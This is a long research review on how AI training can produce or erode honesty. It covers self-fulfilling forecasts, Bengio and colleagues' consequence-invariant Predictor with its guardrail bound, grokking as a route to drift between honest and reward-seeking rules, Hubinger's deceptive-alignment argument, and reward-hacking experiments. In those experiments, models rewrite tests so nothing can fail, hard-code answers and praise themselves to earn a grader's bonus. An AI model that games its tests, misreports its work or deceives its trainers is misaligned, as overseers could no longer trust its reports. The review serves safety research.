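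Some questions have more than one accurate answer. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if a trusted model publishes a forecast of 10%, but a 99% chance if the model publishes 99%, because depositors would panic. Either forecast would be correct once published. The logarithmic score, where higher is better, averages −0.33 for the first and −0.06 for the second, so training on scores measured after publication would favor the forecast that causes the panic. Requiring the model to be honest does not prevent this, since neither forecast is a lie.

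### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

If every reward for lying comes from the consequences of an answer, developers could try to keep those consequences out of training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that honesty could last under such training. The paper describes requirements for a system called Scientist AI but doesn't present a finished implementation. Many of the researchers work at LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that Bengio co-leads.

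Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. It learns from a fixed set of records that separate measured facts from claims, so "the Earth is flat" is recorded only as something a particular person said. The training loss reaches zero only if every estimate matches the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and the records. Such an answer can be false if the evidence is poor, but it is honest in the sense that it reflects the evidence and does not depend on its own consequences.

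Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the loss, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint must not depend on the effects of using the Predictor's answers. The Predictor is still allowed to learn to forecast those effects, because training compares its forecasts with the posterior and doesn't reward it for bringing about one outcome instead of another. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the difference with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match, which consequence-invariant training would not reward.

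Under these rules, more training pushes the Predictor toward honest answers, and the algorithm gets no information about the benefits of a lie. Separate code makes decisions. In a case like the bank's, it chooses among the self-consistent forecasts by explicit criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. A guardrail also withholds any answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount.

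Bengio and colleagues express consequence-invariance as a symmetry between futures that the prior treats as equivalent. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and published predictions influence its direction. A predictor with the required symmetry can't draw the point toward +5 from every side, because it would have to pull just as strongly toward −5. It could still draw the point toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore protects against a harmful outcome only if that outcome has equivalent alternatives.

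### The bound and its assumptions

Training might pass through a dangerous predictor on its way to the honest target, or stop at one. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a fixed limit, compared with never answering. They group predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. Their Theorem 5.26 then states that at every training step

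probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share in each band is therefore at most C × R. The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is an average over bands, so it can't exceed C × R either. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, that chance would be at most one in a billion. If C were 10¹², the bound would be 1, which is useless.

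The theorem assumes that a finite C exists, and the case for safety depends on C × R being small. For C, Bengio and colleagues argue that no training signal favors dangerous predictors. Training could concentrate on them only if danger correlated with something that affects the updates, such as gradient size. Researchers could test this by checking whether such quantities predict danger among predictors with similar loss.

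The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 10,000 of them in the same direction to let the chatbot harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make them all. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

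But errors in a neural network are often strongly correlated. In Bottman and Oblomkov's models, an update on one program changed the verdict on every program by nearly the same amount. A single defect could produce all 10,000 errors here too. If a Predictor learned to treat releasing an answer as having no effect, it would always estimate zero added risk, and a guardrail with a positive threshold would never trigger.

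The design requires the training loss to give weight to questions about harm, which should penalize this defect. Bengio and colleagues also argue that broad errors tend to move a predictor into a different loss band. However, R is the maximum over all bands, so moving dangerous predictors into another band doesn't necessarily lower it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could stop being rare if dangerous errors lie in directions that hardly change the loss. In practice, neither C nor R can be computed directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

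Bengio and colleagues also respond to the worry that a network could develop goals that its training never rewarded. They reply that such a network would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, so the same rarity argument applies. Another worry is that the Predictor might encode information that its answers leave out. The design requires it to support its estimates with explicit statements and to assign those statements consistent probabilities, but they concede that information it cannot put into words could escape this check. Because exact Bayesian inference is infeasible, they recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when in doubt.

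A weaker result holds without the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the honest target and becomes as safe as that target would be behind the same guardrail. This result depends on the Predictor becoming accurate and on the target being safe, and it does not cover the intermediate models that training produces.

### How the signal could return

Later training runs may use records of what earlier predictions caused, provided those records enter the data as ordinary observations. No update then rewards the earlier Predictor for causing anything. But Q-learning runs by Krueger and colleagues suggest caution, because a learner that counted only immediate reward sometimes gained a delayed benefit anyway, as its own behaviour had shaped its data. Treating published predictions as interventions, as the design requires, should help the next Predictor separate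 their effects from other causes. However, the theorem covers only one run on fixed data, not a long series in which each model influences the data for the next.

Choosing among models is riskier, and the rules forbid selecting a checkpoint by its results after release. Picking one of 20 candidates can raise the chance of a dangerous predictor by a factor of at most 20. But if developers copy the winner, vary it and choose again, ten rounds could raise the chance by a factor of up to 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, which would be enough to offset odds of one in a trillion. Hudson notes that economic competition can also select models this way, even if no developer intends it.

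Hudson also describes a route that needs no further training. A model trained only on past data might recognize, once in use, that its forecasts can affect outcomes, and generalize by choosing the forecasts that will score best. Consequence-invariant training never rewards this, but that doesn't guarantee the model will generalize as intended.

Developers could also place the Predictor inside an agent to check the actions that another model proposes. Bengio and colleagues say that training the Predictor itself on the results of those actions would reintroduce the pressure they want to exclude. Training only the other model could also cause problems. In the MONA loan task, a model in training learned to influence a frozen one. An agent trained for task success with a frozen Predictor as its guardrail might similarly learn which harmful actions the Predictor underestimates. The rarity argument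 would then offer little protection, because the agent would be searching for errors that already exist.

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover adversarial queries. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes larger agentic systems built on the Predictor, which the organization is still researching.

Long tasks create another problem even if the Predictor is honest. Suppose the guardrail allows each answer to add almost 0.01 to the log-odds of harm. If these increases add up, 1,000 answers could multiply the odds by nearly e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate safety check on the whole sequence of answers, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

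## What grokking does and does not imply about late changes in honesty

A model's behaviour can change long after its training score has stopped changing. In grokking, a network performs perfectly on its training data long before it suddenly improves on unseen data. If honesty can change in the same way, a model could answer every training prompt honestly for thousands of steps and then start to behave differently on prompts it has never seen, with no change in its reward.

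### The arithmetic experiments

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The networks learned division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, which trained on half of the division problems and was tested on the other half. Accuracy on the training problems was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen problems showed very little sign of improvement until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become near-perfect. At the team's usual batch size of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the 4,656 training problems.

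The wait was longer with less training data. In a task about combining permutations, when the training set held 25–30% of all problems, each percentage point removed lengthened the median wait by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times as long. With much more data there was hardly any wait, because accuracy on seen and unseen problems rose together.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, let the networks generalize from less than half the data they needed with most other techniques. It can't be essential, because the million-step run generalized without it. Long training didn't always lead to a general solution. On one cubic formula, even networks trained on 95% of the problems only memorized them within the steps allowed.

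### Why the improvement comes late

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network was doing during the long plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and studied the finished weights. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle, add the angles using trigonometric identities and read off the answer. It did this at five frequencies. The team could then remove either those five frequencies or everything else from earlier checkpoints and measure how much the network already relied on the algorithm.

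The network memorized the training problems until about epoch 1,400. It then gradually built the general algorithm until epoch 9,400, although its loss on both training and unseen problems stayed flat. The loss on unseen problems fell suddenly only after that, while weight decay removed the memorized answers.

A similar internal measure might reveal a coming change in honesty, but the team needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers still typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures would therefore be more useful for a second training run than for the first.

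Training can replace memorization with a general solution even when the memorized answers are already all correct. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains this as a competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The training loss favors confident answers, which need large weights, while weight decay favors small ones, so training shifts toward whichever circuit needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every extra example but the general one doesn't, so the general circuit is more efficient above some critical amount of data. The shift is delayed because the general circuit is slower to learn.

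This account predicted that a network could also lose a general solution. Varma and colleagues trained networks on every addition problem, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other problems fell from perfect to near zero. They call this ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on the subset size at which it happened. Of 200 runs with slightly more data than the estimated critical size, at least six ended with a partly general solution.

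But grokking also happens without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) showed examples in which the weights grew larger as the network generalized. In their account, a network first fits the training data by recombining the features it started with, almost like a linear model. Later the features change, and the network finds a solution that works on new data. Generalization is delayed when the initial features suit the task badly, the features change slowly, and there is enough data to generalize eventually but not at once. The researchers could lengthen or remove the delay by changing one number that scales the network's output.

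Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that some other effect of gradient descent also favors the general circuit. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal link between weight size and delayed generalization unclear. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) argued that architecture and data matter most, and that grokking is more likely when the training data carry little information relative to the model's capacity. It also argued that weight decay and the learning rate affect the course of training but can't produce grokking on their own.

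Linear regression is the simplest case in which a model can change while its training error doesn't. If a model has more weights than the data can determine, some combinations of weights have no effect on the training examples but may worsen predictions on new ones. Weight decay multiplies these combinations by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Shrinking them by a factor of 100 takes about 4.6/(ηλ) steps, so halving λ doubles the number of steps. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that linear models trained this way can overfit early, predict badly for a long time and then reach an arbitrarily small error. It also showed that suitable settings remove the delay. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had already produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Long training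 therefore doesn't produce grokking except under particular conditions.

A network that has learned to generalize can lose that ability with further training. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Accuracy on unseen digits peaked at around one million steps and later fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The fall was smaller with weight decay.

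### Three rules with the same score

To apply this to honesty, suppose a grader rewards the honest answer on every training prompt. At least three kinds of model would earn full reward:

- A model with a *patchwork* of separate habits, such as admitting failed tests in programming and declining to guess in medicine.
- A model with a general *honest rule*, which reports whatever its information supports.
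- A model with a general *reward rule*, which predicts what the grader will reward and gives that answer.

All three give the same answers in training, so reward cannot favor one over the others. On new prompts, the honest rule still produces honest answers, the reward rule produces a lie wherever the model expects the grader to reward one, and the patchwork may do either.

Suppose training also pushes the model slowly toward smaller weights. The patchwork needs one habit for each kind of prompt, and each habit takes one unit of weight. The honest rule takes 50 units and the reward rule takes 60, however many kinds of prompt there are. A model might start with the patchwork because single habits are quick to learn. With 30 kinds of prompt, the patchwork also takes the least weight, so more training wouldn't push the model away from it. With 200 kinds, both rules take less weight than the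 patchwork, and the honest rule takes the least. More training gives the push toward smaller weights longer to act, but the variety of prompts determines whether it leads to the patchwork or the honest rule.

In this version, longer training extends honesty to situations that the developers never trained on. If the other general rule were the more efficient one, longer training would instead produce a model that is honest only where the grader is reliable.

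The direction can also change if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose it rewards a false answer on some training prompts, and a model with the honest rule memorizes each of them as an exception, which takes one unit. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as favoring confident answers, the reward rule can cover them all and still take only 60 units. With more than ten exceptions, the honest rule takes more units than the reward rule. A mostly honest model could then turn into one that lies wherever the grader would reward it, without earning any more reward in training. If the mistakes are random, no general rule predicts them, so a model with the reward rule has to memorize them too, and the honest rule still takes fewer units. On this account, a grader with a consistent bias is more dangerous to honesty than one that makes random mistakes.

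Nobody has measured how much a real model must learn to follow an honesty rule or a reward rule. Honesty may require little new learning because language models already represent something like truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of Llama 3 8B to tell whether a sentence about the language someone speaks was true, with over 95% accuracy. If Kumar and colleagues are right, a rule that uses existing features needs little slow feature learning. A reward rule also requires the model to represent the grader's mistakes, but language models learn a great deal about people's preferences from their training text, so this may take little extra learning.

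The pressure need not favor small weights, either. A KL penalty favors the reference model's habits, whether or not they follow from a simple rule. Varma and colleagues also expect realistic models to contain many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. Their explanation of the sudden jump requires a gap between inefficient circuits that are learned quickly and efficient circuits that are learned slowly. Without such a gap, honesty might change gradually, or at different times on different subjects.

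### The difference from a lie that earns more

A lie that is rewarded but rare can stay rare for much of training and then quickly become common. This can look much like grokking, which also has a long plateau followed by a rapid change. But the two have different causes, and a developer would need different measurements to detect them.

| | Take-off of a rewarded lie | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward before the change | Below what the lie would earn | Already at its maximum |
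| What favors the new behaviour | Extra reward | A slower pressure, such as weight decay |
| What lengthens the wait | A rarer lie or a smaller reward lead | Weaker pressure or less data |
| Where the change is visible | On training prompts | On new prompts |

A developer could tell the take-off apart from drift between equally rewarded rules by making the lie and the truth earn the same reward. That would stop the take-off but not the drift.

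Much of what researchers call grokking in reinforcement learning belongs in the middle column. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic programming puzzles. The share of training problems it solved completely stayed low for a long time, then rose sharply, and continued training eventually caused a collapse. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same plateau and jump. These models were discovering how to earn reward on the training problems rather than generalizing after they had mastered them. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of such plateaus and also compares them to grokking. This work makes it more plausible that a model could discover a rewarded lie late in training, but it provides no evidence about whether a model would switch to lying when lying brings no extra reward.

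### Late changes in language models

The arithmetic networks trained on the same few thousand examples many times, but a language model usually trains on most of its pretraining text about once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalization under those conditions, using ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each sample of training text, they found the checkpoint after which the loss stayed low, then compared that checkpoint with the model's scores on related benchmark questions.

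The benchmark scores improved later than the training loss. The lag varied by subject and was longer for material the model had learned late. If honesty generalized in this way, a model could become honest about medicine long before it became honest about its own code, so testing it on a single date or subject would be weak evidence of its overall honesty.

The evidence for sudden jumps is weaker. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint after which the model consistently answered them correctly, so the grouping itself partly creates a sharp rise at that checkpoint. The model was also still training on new text, so its benchmark improvement may have come from that text rather than from slowly reorganizing what it had already learned.

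Ravfogel and colleagues found a late change that concerns truth more directly. They trained small transformers on pairs of artificial facts. Both facts were correct in 99% of the pairs, and random answers replaced both in the rest. The networks memorized the correct facts within 1,000 batches, but it took about 7,500 batches before their internal activity abruptly began to separate true pairs from false ones.

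Even here, the cause looks more like a rare training signal than grokking. A network that detects a false first fact in a pair can predict the second one better, so its training loss could still fall. The change came later when false pairs were rarer. The networks also learned to represent whether a statement was true, which a model needs to be honest but could equally use to lie.

Weight decay is probably too weak to cause grokking in many reinforcement-learning runs. In their grokking experiments, Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. At those settings, weight decay shrinks an unused combination of weights by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 steps. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a weight decay of 0.1, which are plausible values for training a large language model, it shrinks the combination by only 0.1% over the same number of steps. If honesty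 changes late in such a run without any change in reward, slow changes in the model's features are a more likely cause than grokking.

### The search for grokked deception

No published experiment appears to show a model grokking deception, meaning that it became deceptive after its training performance was already perfect and without earning more reward. The closest result is in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a paper on emergent misalignment. This occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The main study covered 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

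The broad misbehaviour appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. In a further test with medical training data, stopping training early kept the misbehaviour from spreading to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. The extra training thus made some models less truthful on subjects it did not cover, while teaching them little more about the task.

But the examples were bad from the beginning, so the models did not become dishonest through honest training. "Nearly finished" also means the loss could still fall, and a small remaining signal could explain the late change without any competition between equally good solutions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini became more misaligned as reinforcement learning progressed, but that training rewarded incorrect answers.

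Some researchers have trained models to deceive and found that the deception survived later safety training. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that such experiments show deception can persist once someone has trained it into a model, but not that it would arise by itself.

A direct test would train a model on prompts where the honest rule and the reward rule earn the same reward, then test it on prompts where the two rules give different answers. Training would have to continue long after the reward stopped rising. Repeating the run with different amounts of weight decay and numbers of training prompts would show whether the conditions for grokking also apply to honesty.

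### Does training forget its path?

If a slow pressure always leads to the same solution, a model's early honesty will not affect whether it ends up honest. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* calls this low path dependence. Under high path dependence, training runs with the same set-up can produce very different models, depending on what each model learned along the way.

Hubinger thinks high and low path dependence are both plausible, and leans slightly toward low. He cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the arithmetic networks reached the exact algorithm whatever they had been doing during the plateau. His evidence for high path dependence includes copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after researchers fine-tuned them on the same data, and reinforcement-learning runs that succeed or fail by chance.

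Grokking is weaker evidence about honesty than it seems, however. Modular addition has one correct answer for every problem, so all networks that generalize perfectly give the same answers. But several rules for honesty can fit the same training data and still give different answers on other inputs. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also describes a task that networks learned by either of two mechanisms. GPT-2 models split about evenly between them, while Pythia models tended to learn one if they had been pretrained and the other if they started from scratch. Model size had little effect on which mechanism they learned, so scaling up a model may not erase the influence of its starting point.

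Hubinger is concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training as a way to get through it and pursue some other goal later. Such a model might answer honestly for as long as honesty serves that goal. His best guess is that deceptive alignment is the default outcome whether path dependence is high or low.

If the outcome of training depends heavily on the path it takes, he expects a model to develop rough goals early on and an understanding of the training process soon after. Correcting those goals would take many small updates, but the model's training behaviour could improve faster if it came to pursue a rough goal over the long term, because it would then have a reason to do whatever earns reward. After that, reward would no longer push its goals in any direction.

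Under low path dependence, Hubinger argues that a deceptive model is easier to specify, because only a few goals match what the developers want, while almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to cooperate during training. But a deceptive model also has to do more reasoning for each answer, so a preference for fast computation would count against it. Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on such a preference, because models that generalize well tend to use more computation.

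The main counterargument is that a model can acquire honest goals first and then keep them. A pretrained model already has concepts such as following instructions and acting ethically, and early fine-tuning could lead it to pursue them before it acquires long-term goals. Once it does, becoming deceptive would bring no extra reward. There is also no obvious gradual route to deception, because slightly extending the time horizon of a short-term goal gives the model no reason to cooperate for a distant benefit and may lower its current reward.

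Hubinger agrees that a model with the right goals would be stable. But he expects training to teach the model about the world, including its own training, before its goals are right, because improving a goal brings smaller and smaller gains. He is less sure of this when the training objective is very simple, as in pretraining.

Some evidence suggests that early traits persist. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. After the usual later training, the resulting models still scored better on alignment tests than models that had received only that later training. Text about misaligned AI made models less aligned, so bad traits acquired early may persist as well. Neither result shows what would happen under long reinforcement learning that rewards lies. In Geodesic's toy model, such training eventually overrides early habits.

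The order of the training data seems to matter less consistently. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared different orders in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. One order improved accuracy on one kind of question sentence by about 9 percentage points on average, but it didn't help the largest model. Most other grammatical skills changed little.

Still, training runs could give consistent results even if the path matters. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) hypothesizes that different models acquire skills in a similar order. If models also acquire honesty, long-term goals and knowledge of the training process in a similar order, every run could follow much the same path and reach the same result. A developer who saw the same result in ten runs might conclude that early training doesn't matter, then change the pretraining data and get a different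 kind of model.

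## Reward hacking that starts late in training

Reward hacking provides the clearest examples of bad behaviour that earns more reward but still takes a long time to spread. Many hacks are dishonest. For example, a model that replaces a program's tests with ones that can't fail, then submits the program as a working solution, misrepresents what it has done. Because software can detect many hacks, researchers can measure how common they are at every training step.

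### Dating the onset

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measures the onset of reward hacking by t₅₀, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. If a run never reaches that level, the paper uses the run's last step instead.

They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on 992 programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt mentioned, but didn't show, a function that would test the solution. A model could write its own version of that function, and the grader gave full reward if the solution passed either the real tests or the model's. The count of hacks includes failed attempts and correct solutions that came with sabotaged tests. So t₅₀ shows when tampering became common, which may be before it earned much undeserved reward.

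The onset of reward hacking is harder to date when a language model grades open-ended answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made it measurable in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known flaw to the grader. One language model scored the quality of each answer, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward gap is the average difference between the scores with and without the bonus. Onset is the first training step at which this gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both pass set thresholds.

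The researchers calculated onset for 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The choice of thresholds hardly mattered for self-praise on instruction-following tasks, where every pair gave an onset between steps 478 and 492. For a hack that used a particular layout, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443.

### Why self-praise came late

On the same instruction-following tasks, hacking began at step 116 with a bonus for particular words, more than 350 steps earlier than with self-praise. Wang and colleagues explain such differences in timing by how often each feature appeared in good answers before any hack had spread. They measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

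The odds ratio was 1.09 for the favored words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise. A ratio of 0.53 means that if 10% of unsuccessful answers praised themselves, about 5.6% of successful ones would. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, three hacks became common at steps 68, 91 and 460, with odds ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 respectively.

When training reinforces a good answer, it also reinforces whatever else that answer contains. A feature that often accompanies good work can therefore spread before its own bonus has had much effect. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so learning to do the task well initially worked against it. In the waiting-time model, this effect raises or lowers the hack's log-odds independently of its bonus, which can shorten or lengthen the wait.

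Across the six hacks, those with higher odds ratios tended to start earlier (a rank correlation of about −0.83). But six cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how rare a feature was at the start, which should also affect how long the hack takes to appear.

Most of the hacks spread quickly once they began. The layout hack was the exception, probably because the model had difficulty producing the layout. When the researchers asked the original model to use each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. A more capable model might therefore have adopted the layout hack faster.

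The hack that started late in training did the most damage. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

### Predicting the onset before training

Jessica Li of the company Prime Intellect reported in May 2026 that a model's initial rate of hacking carries some information about onset. But Deng and colleagues found that the initial rate doesn't determine onset. Some models with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach t₅₀, while others that rarely hacked at first were soon hacking most of the time. With the same starting model, onset also changed with the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate.

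This is compatible with the waiting-time formula, which assumes a fixed reward lead and a single kind of prompt. A hack earns far more than other answers on problems the model can rarely solve, but has little or no lead on easy ones. Hacking learned on one problem can also spread to the rest.

The SimHack simulator models both effects. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of answers, calculates their advantages roughly as GRPO would, and adjusts the log-odds on all the problems. Deng and colleagues used records of real training runs to estimate how strongly each problem affects the others.

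In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model under one training recipe, then predicted when reward hacking would start in the larger model under eight recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the target recipe were off by 23.5%, because individual runs varied so much.

Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which had a lower learning rate than the rest. This is probably because none of its runs reached t₅₀, so the last step was counted as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the simulator still does better, with an average error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method.

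Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training, these reached t₅₀ 96.6% later on average than four standard orders did. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. The researchers suggest this is because it groups hard problems late in training, when few correct answers are available to compete with hacks. Sampling more answers per problem also led to earlier hacking, since a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack.

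In a second set of runs, the grader also gave full reward to programs that passed only the examples printed in the problem. At the start, many faulty programs did so by accident and far fewer had hard-coded answers, but hard-coding eventually dominated. One program for counting the ways to color a grid returned the right number for three particular grid sizes and zero for every other size.

SimHack can predict how fast a known hack will spread, but only with a detector for that hack and earlier runs on the same problems. Developers therefore can't use it to anticipate a lie that nobody has yet learned to detect.

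### When hacking fades and returns

A hack can become rarer during training and still take over later. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models had permission to rewrite the tests, though no prompt suggested it. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned 3 more.

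For roughly the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because they wrote genuine checks that their faulty solutions failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they rewrote tests less and tried to solve the problems, mostly without success. They then returned to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with statements that only printed text, so nothing could fail. This version dominated the rest of training. All five repetitions with each model followed the same pattern.

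The incentive to hack was present throughout, because tests that could not fail would have earned full reward from the first step. The models temporarily stopped hacking because their first attempts didn't work, so anyone who checked at step 20 would have seen the hacking disappearing.

Wu and Tang argue that the models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward for correct solutions. An example shows why this would matter under GRPO. Suppose one of eight answers hacks successfully and the other seven compile but fail the tests. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives the hack an advantage of about 2.65. If four of those seven are correct instead, the average reward is higher and the rewards are more spread out, so the hack's advantage falls to about 0.77. The four correct answers have the same advantage as the hack, so most of the reinforcement goes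 to honest solutions.

The researchers then changed how easily the models could find correct answers. Phi kept solving easy and medium problems honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama solved fewer of them and did return to it. As in the race between bluffs and honest attempts, being good at the honest task seems to have helped keep the model honest.

They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, with caps between 50 and 10. Both models went back to hacking sooner when the cap was lower. This is stronger evidence than the change of problems, because the problems stayed the same. However, capping only the correct answers also gave hacks a larger share of each update. The experiment shows that the balance between honest and dishonest reward matters, but not how much honest reward is enough to prevent hacking.

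### Long runs without a takeover

A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes reward hacking as the "inevitable consequence" of optimizing a simplified score. A score can't capture everything people want, so training pushes a model toward answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Most graders therefore probably have some exploitable flaw, but a model may not find and exploit it within a realistic number of training steps. In several experiments, reward hacking did not take over.

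No hacking appeared in two of the eight rubric settings, even though the researchers had built in an incentive for it. One setting gave a bonus for phrases of blessing on instruction-following tasks, and the other for a particular layout on medical questions. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced these features in those settings and would have needed many more training steps to discover the bonus.

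In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended coding runs on an easier set of problems from 400 to 800 steps and found no significant change in the level of hacking already reached.

Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report an even longer run in *ViCo*. They trained models to write code that reproduces a chart from an image, using a grader that compares each chart's text, layout, style and color with the original. They continued training to 2,000 steps, twice the usual number, and had GPT-4o judge the charts separately. The grader's and GPT-4o's scores rose together. GPT-4o's score slipped from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500, but the two scores never diverged in the way that would indicate reward hacking.

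The result was very different when a language model with 8 billion parameters replaced the structured grader and judged the charts directly. The training reward soon jumped to near its maximum while independent scores stayed low. Even on simple charts, this judge had agreed poorly with people, with a rank correlation of 0.43, compared to 0.72 for the structured grader. In this task, the quality of the grader mattered more than the number of training steps.

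The result still depends on GPT-4o as the independent check. A hack that fooled both graders would not show up, and on charts with many panels, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings.

A chart can also be a good copy without being truthful. In one of the published examples, the model planned to invent data points and print the original chart's R², a measure of how well a line fits the data, instead of calculating R² from the invented points. That is acceptable when the task is to copy a chart, but it would be dishonest in a report of real results.

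### Older work on over-optimization and capability

Earlier research had already found that pushing a model harder toward an imperfect score can make its answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and co-authors used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained language models against imperfect copies of it and tracked the gold score, which at first rose and then fell. The curve they fitted was

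R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where R is the gain in the gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the size of the imperfect reward model and of its training set.

The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its derivative is zero, and the gain falls back to zero at e times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the score peaks when d is about 10, and the gain is gone when d reaches about 28.

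The curve relates quality to distance from the original model rather than to training time. A run with a strong KL penalty may never reach the peak, while one with a high learning rate and no penalty may pass it early, so the formula can't be used to predict the step at which quality will start to fall. It implies that quality must eventually fall whenever β is positive, but a curve fitted to finished runs can't prove that this holds for longer ones.

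Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the 2022 formula to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, the square root of that divergence, did about as well. The rise and fall therefore look more reliable than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit rule for its effect.

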